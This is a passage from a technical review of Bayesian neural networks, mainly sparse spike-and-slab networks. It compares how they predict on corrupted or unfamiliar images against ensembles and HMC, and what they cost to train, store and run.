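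A likely reason is that both kinds of averaging lower confidence. Any spread helps a single overconfident network, but twenty networks that disagree already provide enough. Adding more spread around each one then makes the average underconfident or adds poor members to it. SWA and SWAG share the same centre, so SWA overtaking SWAG as the ensemble grows suggests that the local spread itself causes the harm. However, all the local distributions were approximations fitted afterwards, and an accurate posterior around each peak might do less harm.

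### Equal weights, stacking and pseudo-BMA

Members of an ensemble need not have equal weight. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared three ways of weighting ten mean-field networks that differed only in their random starts: equal weights, stacking and pseudo-BMA. Pseudo-BMA weights each model by the exponential of its total log score on held-out observations. A model whose total score is five units higher than another's gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight, so pseudo-BMA tends to put most of the weight on one model, much like the Bayesian averaging that Minka criticised.

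Their networks had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and learned a wavy curve from noisy points. When the test points lay outside the range of the training points, equal weights and stacking gave very similar results, and both improved on a single network, especially in estimating uncertainty. Pseudo-BMA was less accurate and captured almost none of the uncertainty. In an easier test, with points only slightly beyond the training range, stacking did a little better than equal weights. In the easier test with six hidden layers, stacking again did best, and pseudo-BMA did better than equal weights.

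They repeated the one-layer comparison with ten HMC runs. The three weightings gave nearly the same predictions, and none improved much on a single run. The runs may have agreed because none explored the posterior fully and all missed the same alternatives, since HMC's intervals for the curve were too narrow in the same study. The study's one-dimensional curves are very different from image classification, but the results give little reason to go beyond equal weights or stacking, at least for ten similar networks.

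### Ensembles of sparse networks

The HMC and ensemble studies used dense networks, so they measure the benefit of varying the weights. One HMC finding may also apply to sparse networks. Most individual weights had about the same spread in the HMC draws as under the prior, so the data constrained them little individually. A spike-and-slab posterior could switch many such weights off, and two configurations that differed only in those weights might make similar predictions. That would be consistent with the small gains from varying the switches in Hubin and Storvik's experiments.

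The most similar alternative to sampling from one sparse posterior is an ensemble of sparse networks, each trained and pruned from its own random start. In both methods the networks differ in configuration and weights, but the ensemble's members come from separate solutions, while the draws of an LBBNN surround a single one. The closest evidence on accuracy is Deng and colleagues' experiment with whole operations, where ten separately trained networks with different structures made slightly fewer errors than ten that shared one structure. Most of the improvement over a single network may still come from separate training, because the ten networks with a shared structure closed more than half of the gap between an ordinary DenseNet and the ten with different structures.

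If sparse networks behave like dense ones, Jordahn and colleagues' rankings suggest that averaging draws from one LBBNN should improve on a typical draw and perhaps on one ordinary sparse network. They also suggest that ten separately trained sparse networks should do better still on familiar data, in both calibration and likelihood. Testing this would require ten draws and ten ensemble members of equal density, with a temperature tuned separately for each average on the same held-out data. Including ten networks with the same configuration but different starting weights would show how much of the ensemble's advantage came from varying the connections.

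## Predictions on inputs unlike the training data

Nearly all the test cases so far came from the same source as the training data, but a network in use also receives two kinds of unfamiliar input. Some inputs have no correct answer, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network that classifies digits, and the best possible output is a prediction with low confidence. Others have a correct answer but look different from the training data, such as a blurred digit. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Low confidence is not enough for a blurred digit that a person can still read. Accurate Bayesian averaging over weights often handles one kind of input well and the other badly.

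### Digits and clothes

Hubin and Storvik ran the first kind of test by swapping two of their data sets. They trained the LBBNN on MNIST and applied it to the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, then reversed the roles. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Higher entropy is better for pictures unlike the training data. With ten classes, the entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and log 10 = 2.30 if each class has a probability of 0.1. A prediction that gives one class 0.95 and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.31.

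A curve for each method shows the share of images unlike the training data whose predictive entropy lies below each possible value. A good curve stays near zero until close to 2.30, the entropy of a uniform prediction. Concrete dropout was overconfident, with predictions far from uniform. The network with a horseshoe prior came closest to uniform predictions. The LBBNN and the two dense Bayesian networks lay between them and did about equally well.

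The horseshoe result is less impressive than its entropy curve suggests, because that network's predictions were also closer to uniform on familiar pictures, which is why it abstained on almost every MNIST digit at the 95% threshold. A network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 for every picture would have a perfect entropy curve on foreign data but could not tell foreign pictures from familiar ones. Hubin and Storvik do not report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well a method's uncertainty separates the two and is 0.5 for guessing.

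Reducing the LBBNN to the median probability model made little difference, and both versions were on par with the dense Bayesian networks. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that varying the configuration helps to recognise pictures unlike the training data. However, the experiment is limited because all the entropy curves come from the last of the ten training runs, and one run cannot show how much the curves vary with the random start. The plots of individual pictures come from the same run. In these plots, 100 draws agreed closely on digits and usually gave uncertain predictions for clothes. The comparison also did not include an ordinarily trained network.

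### HMC on foreign and corrupted photographs

Izmailov and colleagues ran both kinds of test on dense networks in their HMC study. For the first, they trained on CIFAR-10 and used the confidence of the averaged prediction to detect images from either CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures of other objects, or SVHN, which has pictures of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors that use a single ordinarily trained network.

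| Foreign data set | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the deep ensemble on both data sets, but only slightly on CIFAR-100. If the only goal is to detect inputs unlike the training data, the Mahalanobis method with a single network would work better.

The second test used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions at five levels of severity. HMC was the most accurate on the clean pictures but the worst on the corrupted ones. Deep ensembles and Langevin sampling were consistently more robust, and at high severity even a single ordinary network did better. On heavily pixelated pictures, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

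Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the same pattern in smaller networks. With a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy on digits with added fog or brightness, while a Bayesian average with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than guessing. The results for predicted probabilities were more mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average's likelihood and ECE were on average better than the single network's, but much worse than the ensemble's when the corruption was severe.

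### Weights that the data never constrain

The explanation that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues give starts from the black border of the MNIST digits. Some pixels near the edge are zero in every training picture, so the weight w_i from such a pixel to a neuron in the first hidden layer never affects the neuron's sum, and the likelihood is the same for every value of w_i. If the prior also treats w_i as independent of the other weights, Bayes' theorem leaves its distribution unchanged:

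p(w_i | D) = p(w_i)

If a pixel is black in every training image, the data provide no information about its weight, so each posterior draw has a random weight from the prior. This does no harm as long as the pixel stays black, but when a corruption lights it up, the network multiplies the new value by the random weight and passes the result on. In ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, only the penalty affects the unused weight. It pushes the weight to zero, so the network ignores the pixel.

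The random contributions are as often positive as negative, so in a linear model they cancel in the average. A rectified linear unit prevents this because it passes on only positive sums. If the lit pixels add normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a neuron whose sum would otherwise be zero, the neuron's average output is 4.0 instead of zero. Later layers then receive signals that did not occur in training.

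Dead pixels are one case of a direction in which the training inputs do not vary, and the same thing happens along any such direction. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, the exact posterior variance at the input (1, −1) is 2, which is the prior variance. In a convolutional network, the relevant directions are those in which small patches of the image do not vary.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST by adding noise only along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the Bayesian average badly but hardly affected the single network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The theory also fits the results for other corruptions. Random noise disturbs all directions and does great damage, while shifting an image sideways leaves its small patches mostly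 unchanged and does little harm to a convolutional network.

The posterior is correct given its prior, but an independent prior treats a border pixel as just as relevant as a central one, and the training pictures provide no evidence against this. The argument that full averaging is optimal assumes that the prior is right, so it does not guarantee good predictions here. The random weights may even help detect unusual inputs, because draws that weight the newly lit pixels differently will give different predictions, which lowers the averaged confidence.

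### Why a cruder approximation can be more robust

The LBBNN usually uses a mean-field approximation, so HMC's failure may not apply to it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared HMC with a mean-field approximation on a fully connected network for MNIST, with a normal prior and no switches. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Corruption | Single network | Mean-field average | HMC average |
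|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Change of scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The mean-field average was far more robust than HMC to noise and brightness changes, and it beat the single network on three of the six corruptions. The mean-field approximation is overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, as the two-input example showed, but this helps here because much less noise enters the prediction.

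Pixels that are exactly zero in every training image should be an exception, because a mean-field approximation can match the prior on one weight at a time. The good result on brightness, which lights up the border, does not fit this exception. The experiments rescaled the pixels, so black may have entered the network as a nonzero constant. The weights on these pixels would then affect every training prediction, which would favor a mean-field fit with smaller variance on those weights.

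Cooling the posterior also reduces the noise. At T = 0.01, an added variance of 100 falls to 1. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling made HMC much more robust to noise. In the later experiments, cooling helped with some kinds of noise, but it worsened results for brightness and stripes and lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

### Changing the prior or the inputs

The remedy that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose is a prior that depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. They call it EmpCov, and it applies to the first layer only:

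w ~ Normal(0, aΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, ε is a small positive number and I is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the inputs do not vary, Σ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only ε, so the weights along that direction stay close to zero in every draw, much as they do after ordinary training.

The EmpCov prior improved accuracy across most corruptions, especially noise, and brought the Bayesian average roughly level with deep ensembles. However, the average still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further prior. EmpCov also failed to help when the researchers added to the training pictures ten pixels that revealed the label, then removed them at test time. The fully connected network's accuracy was 90.8% with the normal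 prior but 87.0% with EmpCov, because the added pixels varied greatly in training and so received large prior variances.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, kept the prior unchanged and corrected the network's signals instead. Their method, ShiftMatch, transforms the signals at each layer for a batch of corrupted test images so that their means and covariances match those of the training data. With ShiftMatch, the published HMC draws clearly outperformed plain deep ensembles on CIFAR-10-C, but ShiftMatch uses information about the corruption that the plain ensembles did not have. It also improved ensembles, by 12.4% at the highest severity compared with 24.6% for HMC, so much of the HMC gain comes from repairing damage that the ensembles did not have.

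### The same mechanism with a sparse prior

A spike-and-slab prior reduces the noise from dead pixels because most of those pixels' connections are off in any draw. The calculation below derives the size of this effect from the definitions given earlier, not from an experiment.

Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer receives input from 100 pixels that were zero in every training picture, and a corruption sets all of them to 1. Each connection has a prior inclusion probability ψ = 0.1 and a slab variance s² = 1. The training data constrain neither the connection's switch γ nor its weight w, so both keep their prior distributions. Each connection adds γw to the neuron's sum, which has mean zero and variance ψs² = 0.1, compared with a variance of 1 per connection in a dense Bayesian layer with the same slab.

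| Network | Added variance | Standard deviation | Average output of a rectified unit otherwise at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Bayesian layer | 100 | 10 | 4.0 |
| LBBNN, full averaging | 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| LBBNN, median probability model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median probability model removes all 100 connections because their inclusion probability of 0.1 is below 0.5, so they add nothing, whether the remaining weights are sampled or fixed. They also add nothing in the posterior mean network, since each of their weights has a mean of zero. An ordinary dense network with a penalty on its weights reaches the same result without switches, provided training lasts long enough to shrink these weights. On this narrow point, averaging over configurations is worse than using a single network but better than averaging over dense networks.

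The tenfold reduction comes from the product ψs², not from sparsity as such. A dense layer with a prior variance of 0.1 would also have an added variance of 10. A sparse prior with a very wide slab can add more variance than the dense layer in the table. With the values that Høyheim and colleagues use for their mean-field network on the digits, ψ = 0.01 and s = 15, the added variance is 100 × 0.01 × 225 = 225. About 37% of draws would have none of the 100 connections on and be unaffected. The rest would have one or more very large random weights.

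Several assumptions matter here:

- The pixels must enter the network as exactly zero throughout training, and the prior must treat the connections as independent.
- The fitted approximation must have reached the prior for these connections. The mean-field family can represent it exactly, but training may stop too early, particularly if the inclusion probabilities start close to 1.
- The prior inclusion probability must be below one half, or the median probability model would keep all 100 connections.

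The zero for the median probability model also does not extend to other directions in which the training inputs did not vary. If two pixels always had the same value in training, the model may keep a connection from only one of them, and corrupting that pixel would then change the prediction.

Nobody appears to have tested this calculation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried Laplace, Student-t and other priors without solving the problem, but none of those priors allows a weight to be exactly zero. The clothing pictures in Hubin and Storvik's experiment are probably bright at many pixels that are always black in MNIST, and the first layer's mean inclusion probability of 0.084 suggests that the median probability model drops most connections from those pixels. The entropy curves are similar before and after connections are dropped, which hints that the noise was small in that network,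 but entropy on clothes does not measure accuracy on corrupted digits. A direct test would fit one LBBNN to MNIST and compare the prediction rules on digits with noise or added brightness.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly compare single networks with ensembles and with approximations around one solution. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per method. Of the methods they tested, Monte Carlo dropout is the closest to averaging over sparse configurations. BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, but each has its own scaling factors for the inputs and outputs of every layer. The first three columns of results are for CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, and the last is for detecting SVHN images.

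| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.558 | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.578 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.547 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.575 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.924 |

The single network classified more than half of the corrupted pictures correctly, but it was so confident in its errors that its NLL was worse than the 2.30 from uniform guessing. Dropout improved accuracy by two percentage points and reduced both the NLL and the ECE, but it did not improve detection. The deep ensemble was best on every measure except accuracy, where it and dropout were nearly equal. Even so, its ECE of 0.206 means that its stated probabilities are unreliable on such pictures.

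Disagreement among the members helps explain the ranking. Zamyatin and colleagues measured it by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. On SVHN it was 0.277 for the deep ensemble, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble, whose members were nearly identical. The draws of an LBBNN also lie around one solution, so this measure would show whether thousands of differing switches make their predictions differ meaningfully.

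These comparisons again leave out temperature scaling. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) includes it in a test on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with no tuning on corrupted data. The paper's method fits a posterior around one trained solution, and it gave better predicted probabilities than Monte Carlo dropout. But a single network with temperature scaling had a lower NLL than the fitted posterior at every severity of corruption, though the two were close on ECE and a similar score. Deep ensembles beat both the fitted posterior and dropout at every severity, and their lead grew at the highest.

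Other Bayesian designs keep an advantage under corruption. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) builds uncertainty into the attention step of a transformer. On CIFAR-10-C, the NLL of its deterministic counterpart rose from 0.84 to 1.72 as the corruption became more severe, while the probabilistic version remained more accurate. This result supports a particular architecture but is not evidence for or against switching connections at random.

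The difference between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying accurately is clearest with small training sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and their Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding scores from deterministic networks. But Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that HMC classified ordinary MNIST digits less accurately than a single network when training data were very scarce. After training on 50 images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and the single network 66.4%. After 100, the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and after 1,000 the two methods were equal. In a small sample, many input directions are constant by chance, so even ordinary test images differ from the training images along directions where the data did not constrain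 the weights.

Large ensembles show a milder version of the same trade-off. When Jordahn and colleagues added local uncertainty around each member of an ensemble of ten or twenty networks, detection of inputs unlike the training data improved slightly, but likelihood on familiar data fell, as described earlier. The best approximation for detecting unfamiliar inputs depended on the data set and the network.

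## Measured cost of training, storage and inference

Evaluating ten draws from an LBBNN need not take ten times as long as running one ordinary network, because each draw uses only a small share of the connections. The time saved depends on the hardware, and training and storage also take time and memory. For example, the digit network with layers of 784, 400, 600 and 10 units has 559,600 connections. In Hubin and Storvik's results, an average draw uses 9.0% of them and the median probability model uses 7.9%.

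### Storage and multiplications

Full averaging must store an inclusion probability, a mean and a standard deviation for every connection, about 1.68 million numbers in total. Hubin and Storvik call this a bottleneck. The median probability model with mean weights must store about 44,200 weights and their positions. The table compares the prediction rules with an ordinary network. Multiplications are counted per picture, and the last column assumes that the processor also multiplies by the zeros.

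| Rule | Numbers stored | Multiplications, skipping zeros | Multiplications, including zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 559,600 | 559,600 | 559,600 |
| Full averaging, 10 draws | 1,678,800 | 504,000 | 5,596,000 |
| Full averaging, 100 draws | 1,678,800 | 5,036,000 | 55,960,000 |
| Posterior mean network | 559,600 | 559,600 | 559,600 |
| Median model, sampled weights, 10 draws | 88,400 and positions | 442,000 | 5,596,000 |
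| Median model, mean weights | 44,200 and positions | 44,200 | 559,600 |

If the processor skips zeros, ten draws need slightly fewer multiplications than one dense pass, and a hundred draws need about as many as nine dense passes.

Recording which connections are on takes one bit per connection, or 70 kilobytes in total. With four bytes per weight, the median probability model fits in about 250 kilobytes, compared with 2.2 megabytes for the ordinary network and 6.7 megabytes for the full posterior. The 935-weight network by Høyheim and colleagues would fit in less than 8 kilobytes, with four bytes for each weight and four for its position. This saving applies only to the selected network, not to averaging over configurations.

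A user can avoid storing the full posterior by saving a fixed set of draws and reusing them for every picture. Ten saved draws take about 2.7 megabytes, and sets of up to 24 draws take less space than the posterior. Each averaged probability has the same standard error as with fresh draws, but the errors are no longer independent across pictures.

Hubin and Storvik give full averaging a density of 100%. This matches the share of connections stored, but ten draws use far fewer. A connection with inclusion probability α is off in all ten draws with probability (1 − α)^10. If every connection had α = 0.09, ten draws would use 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, of the connections at least once. Unequal inclusion probabilities with the same mean give a lower share, because the most likely connections appear repeatedly. For example, if 7.9% of the connections were always on and the rest had α = 0.012, ten draws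 would use about 18%.

The table leaves out the work of generating the draws. Each new draw takes one random number per switch and another for each open connection's weight. That is about 610,000 random numbers, twelve times the number of multiplications the draw then needs for one picture. This extra work hardly matters if the same draw is used for thousands of pictures, but it could make up most of the computation if the network generates new draws for each picture.

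### Hardware that skips zeros

Standard neural network software represents a layer as a full grid of numbers, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Predicting with ten sampled sparse networks therefore requires as much computation as ten passes through a dense network. A GPU (graphics processor) can run the passes in parallel, so the waiting time may grow less than tenfold, but the total computation stays the same.

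To skip the zeros, the software must store only the open connections and look up the matching input for each one. In an irregular pattern, these lookups are scattered across memory, whereas GPUs are fast because they process blocks of adjacent numbers. Suppose a multiplication in sparse form takes c times as long as one in a dense block. A draw with 9% density then takes as long as 0.09c dense passes, so the sparse form is faster only if c is below about 11. Ten draws would take as long as 4.5 dense passes if c were 5, compared with 0.9 if c were 1.

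Many standard sparse-matrix routines were designed for scientific problems in which far fewer than 1% of the entries are non-zero. At a density near 10%, they may bring little or no gain on a GPU. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have been able to skip some zeros in hardware, but only if at most two of every four adjacent weights are non-zero. This at most doubles the speed of the multiplications, while a density of 9% would in principle allow a factor of 11. If switches were on independently with probability 0.09, about 380 of a draw's 139,900 groups of four would still break this pattern by having three or four open connections, and the user would have to change them or handle them separately.

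Hubin and Storvik report training times but not prediction times, as do Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, so their results show how few connections a sampled network needs but not how much faster this makes prediction.

Sparsity does not shorten the training of an LBBNN either, because every training step processes the full layout, however sparse the final network is. The soft switches are almost never exactly zero, and sampling each neuron's summed input uses the mean and variance of every connection.

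### Training time

Hubin and Storvik timed each pass through the training data, called an epoch, on an RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The table lists seconds per epoch, and its last column gives the total time for all 250 epochs on the digits.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | PHONEME | MNIST, 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.03 | 6 min |
| Concrete dropout | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 14 min |
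| Horseshoe prior | 4.3 | 4.6 | 0.14 | 18 min |
| Dense Bayesian, normal prior | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.20 | 21 min |
| LBBNN, mean-field | 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.43 | 35 min |
| LBBNN, full covariance | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.51 | 40 min |

The mean-field LBBNN has three parameters per connection and the dense Bayesian network has two, so one would expect the LBBNN to take about 1.5 times as long. It took 1.6 times as long on MNIST and 1.5 times on Fashion-MNIST, but 2.1 times on PHONEME. On the two image data sets, the LBBNN took six times as long as the ordinary network, a larger difference than the number of parameters would explain, probably because the ordinary network also needs no random numbers. Hubin and Storvik caution that the times depend on how they programmed each method and on how busy the server was.

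Training one mean-field LBBNN on the digits takes about as long as training six ordinary networks, which could be used as a deep ensemble. The ensemble would store 3.4 million numbers, twice as many as the LBBNN. On hardware that does not skip zeros, the ensemble would be faster to run, because it would need six dense passes per picture, while ten LBBNN draws need ten.

Sampling each neuron's summed input makes the LBBNN much faster to train. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues measured approximate times per epoch on an Nvidia A10 GPU.

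| Training method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Summed input | 4 s | 7 s |
| Soft switches | 13 s | 18 s |
| Summed input with flows | 17 s | 28 s |

Times are comparable only within the same study, since soft switches took 13 seconds here and 8.4 seconds in Hubin and Storvik's measurements with the same layout and batch size. Sampling the summed input cuts training time by 69% for the fully connected network and 61% for the convolutional one, partly because a step with 100 pictures needs 101,000 random numbers instead of 1.1 million.

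The saving from replacing soft switches with the summed input came with a mean accuracy loss of 0.14 percentage points under full averaging. Across the six combinations of network and data set, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.80 points to a gain of 0.63. Adding flows made training take about four times as long and raised accuracy by 0.81 points on average. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues use two flows per layer with two transformations each, and every transformation has its own network with two hidden layers of 250 neurons. If each network has one output for every element of κ and m, the four networks for the first layer alone add about 2.6 million weights, including those that the ordering restriction sets to zero.

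A similar shortcut works for spiking networks, whose neurons send each other on-or-off pulses over several time steps. In *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian*, Zheng, Liu and Yang (2026) give each neuron a random firing threshold. During training, they compute the probability that each neuron fires from the mean and variance of its input, instead of simulating every pulse. With 64 time steps, this reduced training time from 137 seconds to about 7, with nearly the same accuracy on the digits.

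The summed-input shortcut is less useful for prediction. It needs two dense multiplications per connection, one for the mean and one for the variance. The first layer's results are the same for every draw, so the software can compute them once, but ten draws still need about 5.5 million multiplications, almost as many as ten dense passes. The method also cannot take advantage of a sparse configuration.

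### How many draws are enough

If the individual draws' probabilities for the true class have mean m and standard deviation s, the average of R independent draws has a standard error of s/√R. Halving this error takes four times as many draws. The effect on log loss shrinks faster. Expanding −log p around m gives a first-order term that averages to zero and a second-order term that does not:

extra loss from using R draws ≈ s² / (2Rm²)

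For a picture with m = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the extra loss is about 0.04 with one draw, 0.004 with ten and 0.0004 with a hundred. For a picture with m = 0.1 and the same s, the extra loss is 49 times as large, so it is still about 0.02 with a hundred draws. A test set with many difficult or corrupted pictures therefore needs more draws than an easy one.

Zheng and colleagues varied the number of runs for a network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons and eight time steps per run. If the extra loss is inversely proportional to the number of runs, n, the NLL should equal a + b/n. The results for 2 and 40 runs give a = 0.0319 and b = 0.0122, which predict the other two results.

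| Runs | Measured NLL | NLL from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| 2 | 0.0380 | used to set the constants |
| 16 | 0.0327 | 0.0327 |
| 40 | 0.0322 | used to set the constants |

Cutting the number of runs from 40 to two reduced computation by 95% and changed the results very little. The NLL rose by 0.006, and accuracy fell from 99.07% to 99.01%, a difference of six images in 10,000.

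Zheng and colleagues count each time step as one sample and suggest that about 16 samples give good estimates of uncertainty. The grouping of the steps also matters, since two runs of eight steps had an NLL of 0.038, while one run of 16 steps had an NLL of 0.065. Their network randomizes the neurons' thresholds, not which connections are on. Diminishing returns should hold for an LBBNN as well, because they follow from averaging independent draws, but the number 16 may not.

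The LBBNN results suggest that accuracy improves little beyond ten draws. With soft switches, Hubin and Storvik reached 98.1% on MNIST and 88.3% on Fashion-MNIST with ten draws, and Skaaret-Lund and colleagues reached 98.1% and 88.7% with a hundred. The comparison is rough because the two groups used separate implementations. A direct test would compute accuracy, NLL and ECE from the first 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 draws of the same fitted network.

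### Making only part of the network random

If only the last layers vary between draws, the earlier layers need to run only once per picture. In the digit network, the output layer has 6,000 of the 559,600 connections. If only that layer is random, a hundred draws take 553,600 + 100 × 6,000 multiplications, about as many as two dense passes, and need no special hardware.

The saving in computation grows with the size of the fixed part. Høyheim and colleagues' small LBBNN on top of a vision transformer has roughly 0.2 million connections. The transformer performs about 17 billion multiplications per image at the usual image size, so a hundred draws from the small network add only about 0.1% to that number. However, averaging over these draws covers only the uncertainty in the small network.

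Another option is to vary a few parameters throughout the network. In *Make Me a BNN*, Franchi, Laurent and colleagues start with a network trained in the usual way and add random noise to its normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. They then retrain only the scale and offset parameters of those layers for a few epochs, typically in three or four copies. The table gives their results for a 50-layer convolutional network. Monte Carlo batch normalization varies the averages used for rescaling and needs no retraining.

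| Method | Training hours | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.7 | 95.1% | 0.211 | 0.031 | 0.905 |
| Monte Carlo batch normalization | 1.7 | 95.0% | 0.168 | 0.007 | 0.830 |
| Noisy normalization layers | 2.0 | 95.0% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.828 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.8 | 96.0% | 0.136 | 0.008 | 0.713 |

The noisy layers took 71% less training time than the ensemble. They achieved 68% of the ensemble's improvement in NLL over the single network on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, but did not improve accuracy on either dataset. Monte Carlo batch normalization did nearly as well with no additional training. Both methods still run the network several times per prediction, so they do not save prediction time.

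In *Sparse Bayesian Networks*, Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury (2024) also reduce the resources needed for training by limiting the number of Bayesian parameters in networks for medical images. "Sparse" here means that few parameters have a distribution, and the other connections can still be active.

### Low-rank posteriors

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write a layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, W = AB^T, and learn a distribution over the entries of A and B. A layer with m inputs and n outputs has mn weights, but the two factors have only r(m + n) entries, where the rank r is a small number the user chooses.

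Setting r = 16 in the first two layers of the digit network and leaving the output layer unchanged would give about 40,900 random quantities, each with a mean and a standard deviation. Storing them would take about as much space as the median probability model with sampled weights. One draw would need only about 40,900 multiplications if the software multiplies by the two factors in turn, all in dense blocks that a GPU processes efficiently. Toure and Stephens did not test this network, and it is unknown whether a rank of 16 would be accurate enough.

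The largest test used a transformer to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A separate benchmark measured memory and time per epoch, with the same settings for each method.

| Method | Parameters | Peak memory | Time per epoch | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank Bayesian | 1.5 million | 358 MB | 5.9 s | 80.6% | 0.527 |
| Full-rank Bayesian | 19.8 million | 721 MB | 6.5 s | 75.2% | 0.552 |
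| Deep ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 670 MB | 19.0 s | 82.5% | 0.434 |

The low-rank network had 93% fewer parameters than the full-rank one and used half the memory, but each epoch was only 9% faster. One possible reason is that Toure and Stephens form the full matrix W from its factors before using it. The gap was larger for complete training runs, which took 8.2 minutes for the low-rank network, 23.1 for the full-rank one and 64.7 for the ensemble. Toure and Stephens found hardly any gain in speed on smaller networks.

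Despite the saving, the low-rank posterior predicted better than the full-rank one here. But a single ordinary transformer outperformed both posteriors, with 81.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.490. In a smaller network that predicted deaths in intensive care, the low-rank version had 70% fewer parameters than the full-rank version but a worse NLL, at 0.433 against 0.401. The low-rank version was, however, better at recognising patients unlike those in the training data, with an AUROC of 0.802 against 0.770.

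### Distillation and sparse ensembles

Distillation moves the cost of averaging from prediction to training. One computes the averaged probabilities p̄ for many inputs and trains a single network, the student, to reproduce them. For each input, the student's probabilities s_k should minimise

−Σ_k p̄_k log s_k

Computing the averaged predictions used to train a student network requires six million network evaluations for 60,000 training digits and a hundred draws, but only once. A student with the same dense layout then needs one pass per picture and 559,600 stored weights. On hardware that does not skip zeros, prediction takes a tenth of the computation of ten draws. The student gives one list of probabilities, which does not show whether uncertainty comes from disagreement between draws or from uncertainty within each draw. It may also differ from the average on inputs unlike its training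 data. Hubin and Storvik, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, and Høyheim and colleagues do not report distilling an LBBNN, so their work does not measure the resulting loss in accuracy or calibration. The posterior mean network is a simpler substitute that needs no further training. In Hubin and Storvik's tests, its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of full averaging for the mean-field LBBNN and within 0.4 for the full-covariance version.

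An ensemble of ten separately pruned networks at 7.9% density would store about 442,000 weights and their positions. If the hardware skipped zeros, the ensemble would need about 442,000 multiplications per picture, slightly fewer than ten LBBNN draws. The main burden would be training. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues note that repeated pruning produces sparser networks than pruning once, but takes more computation. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights and is followed by a full training run, getting below 7.9% takes 12 rounds, or 13 runs including the initial one. At the speed of Hubin and Storvik's ordinary network, that is 74 minutes per network and about 12 hours for ten, compared with 35 minutes for one mean-field LBBNN. Pruning and retraining each network only once would take about two hours for all ten, possibly with lower accuracy. The ensemble times are estimates, since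 the LBBNN studies did not time such an ensemble. Training the ten networks at the same time on separate machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.
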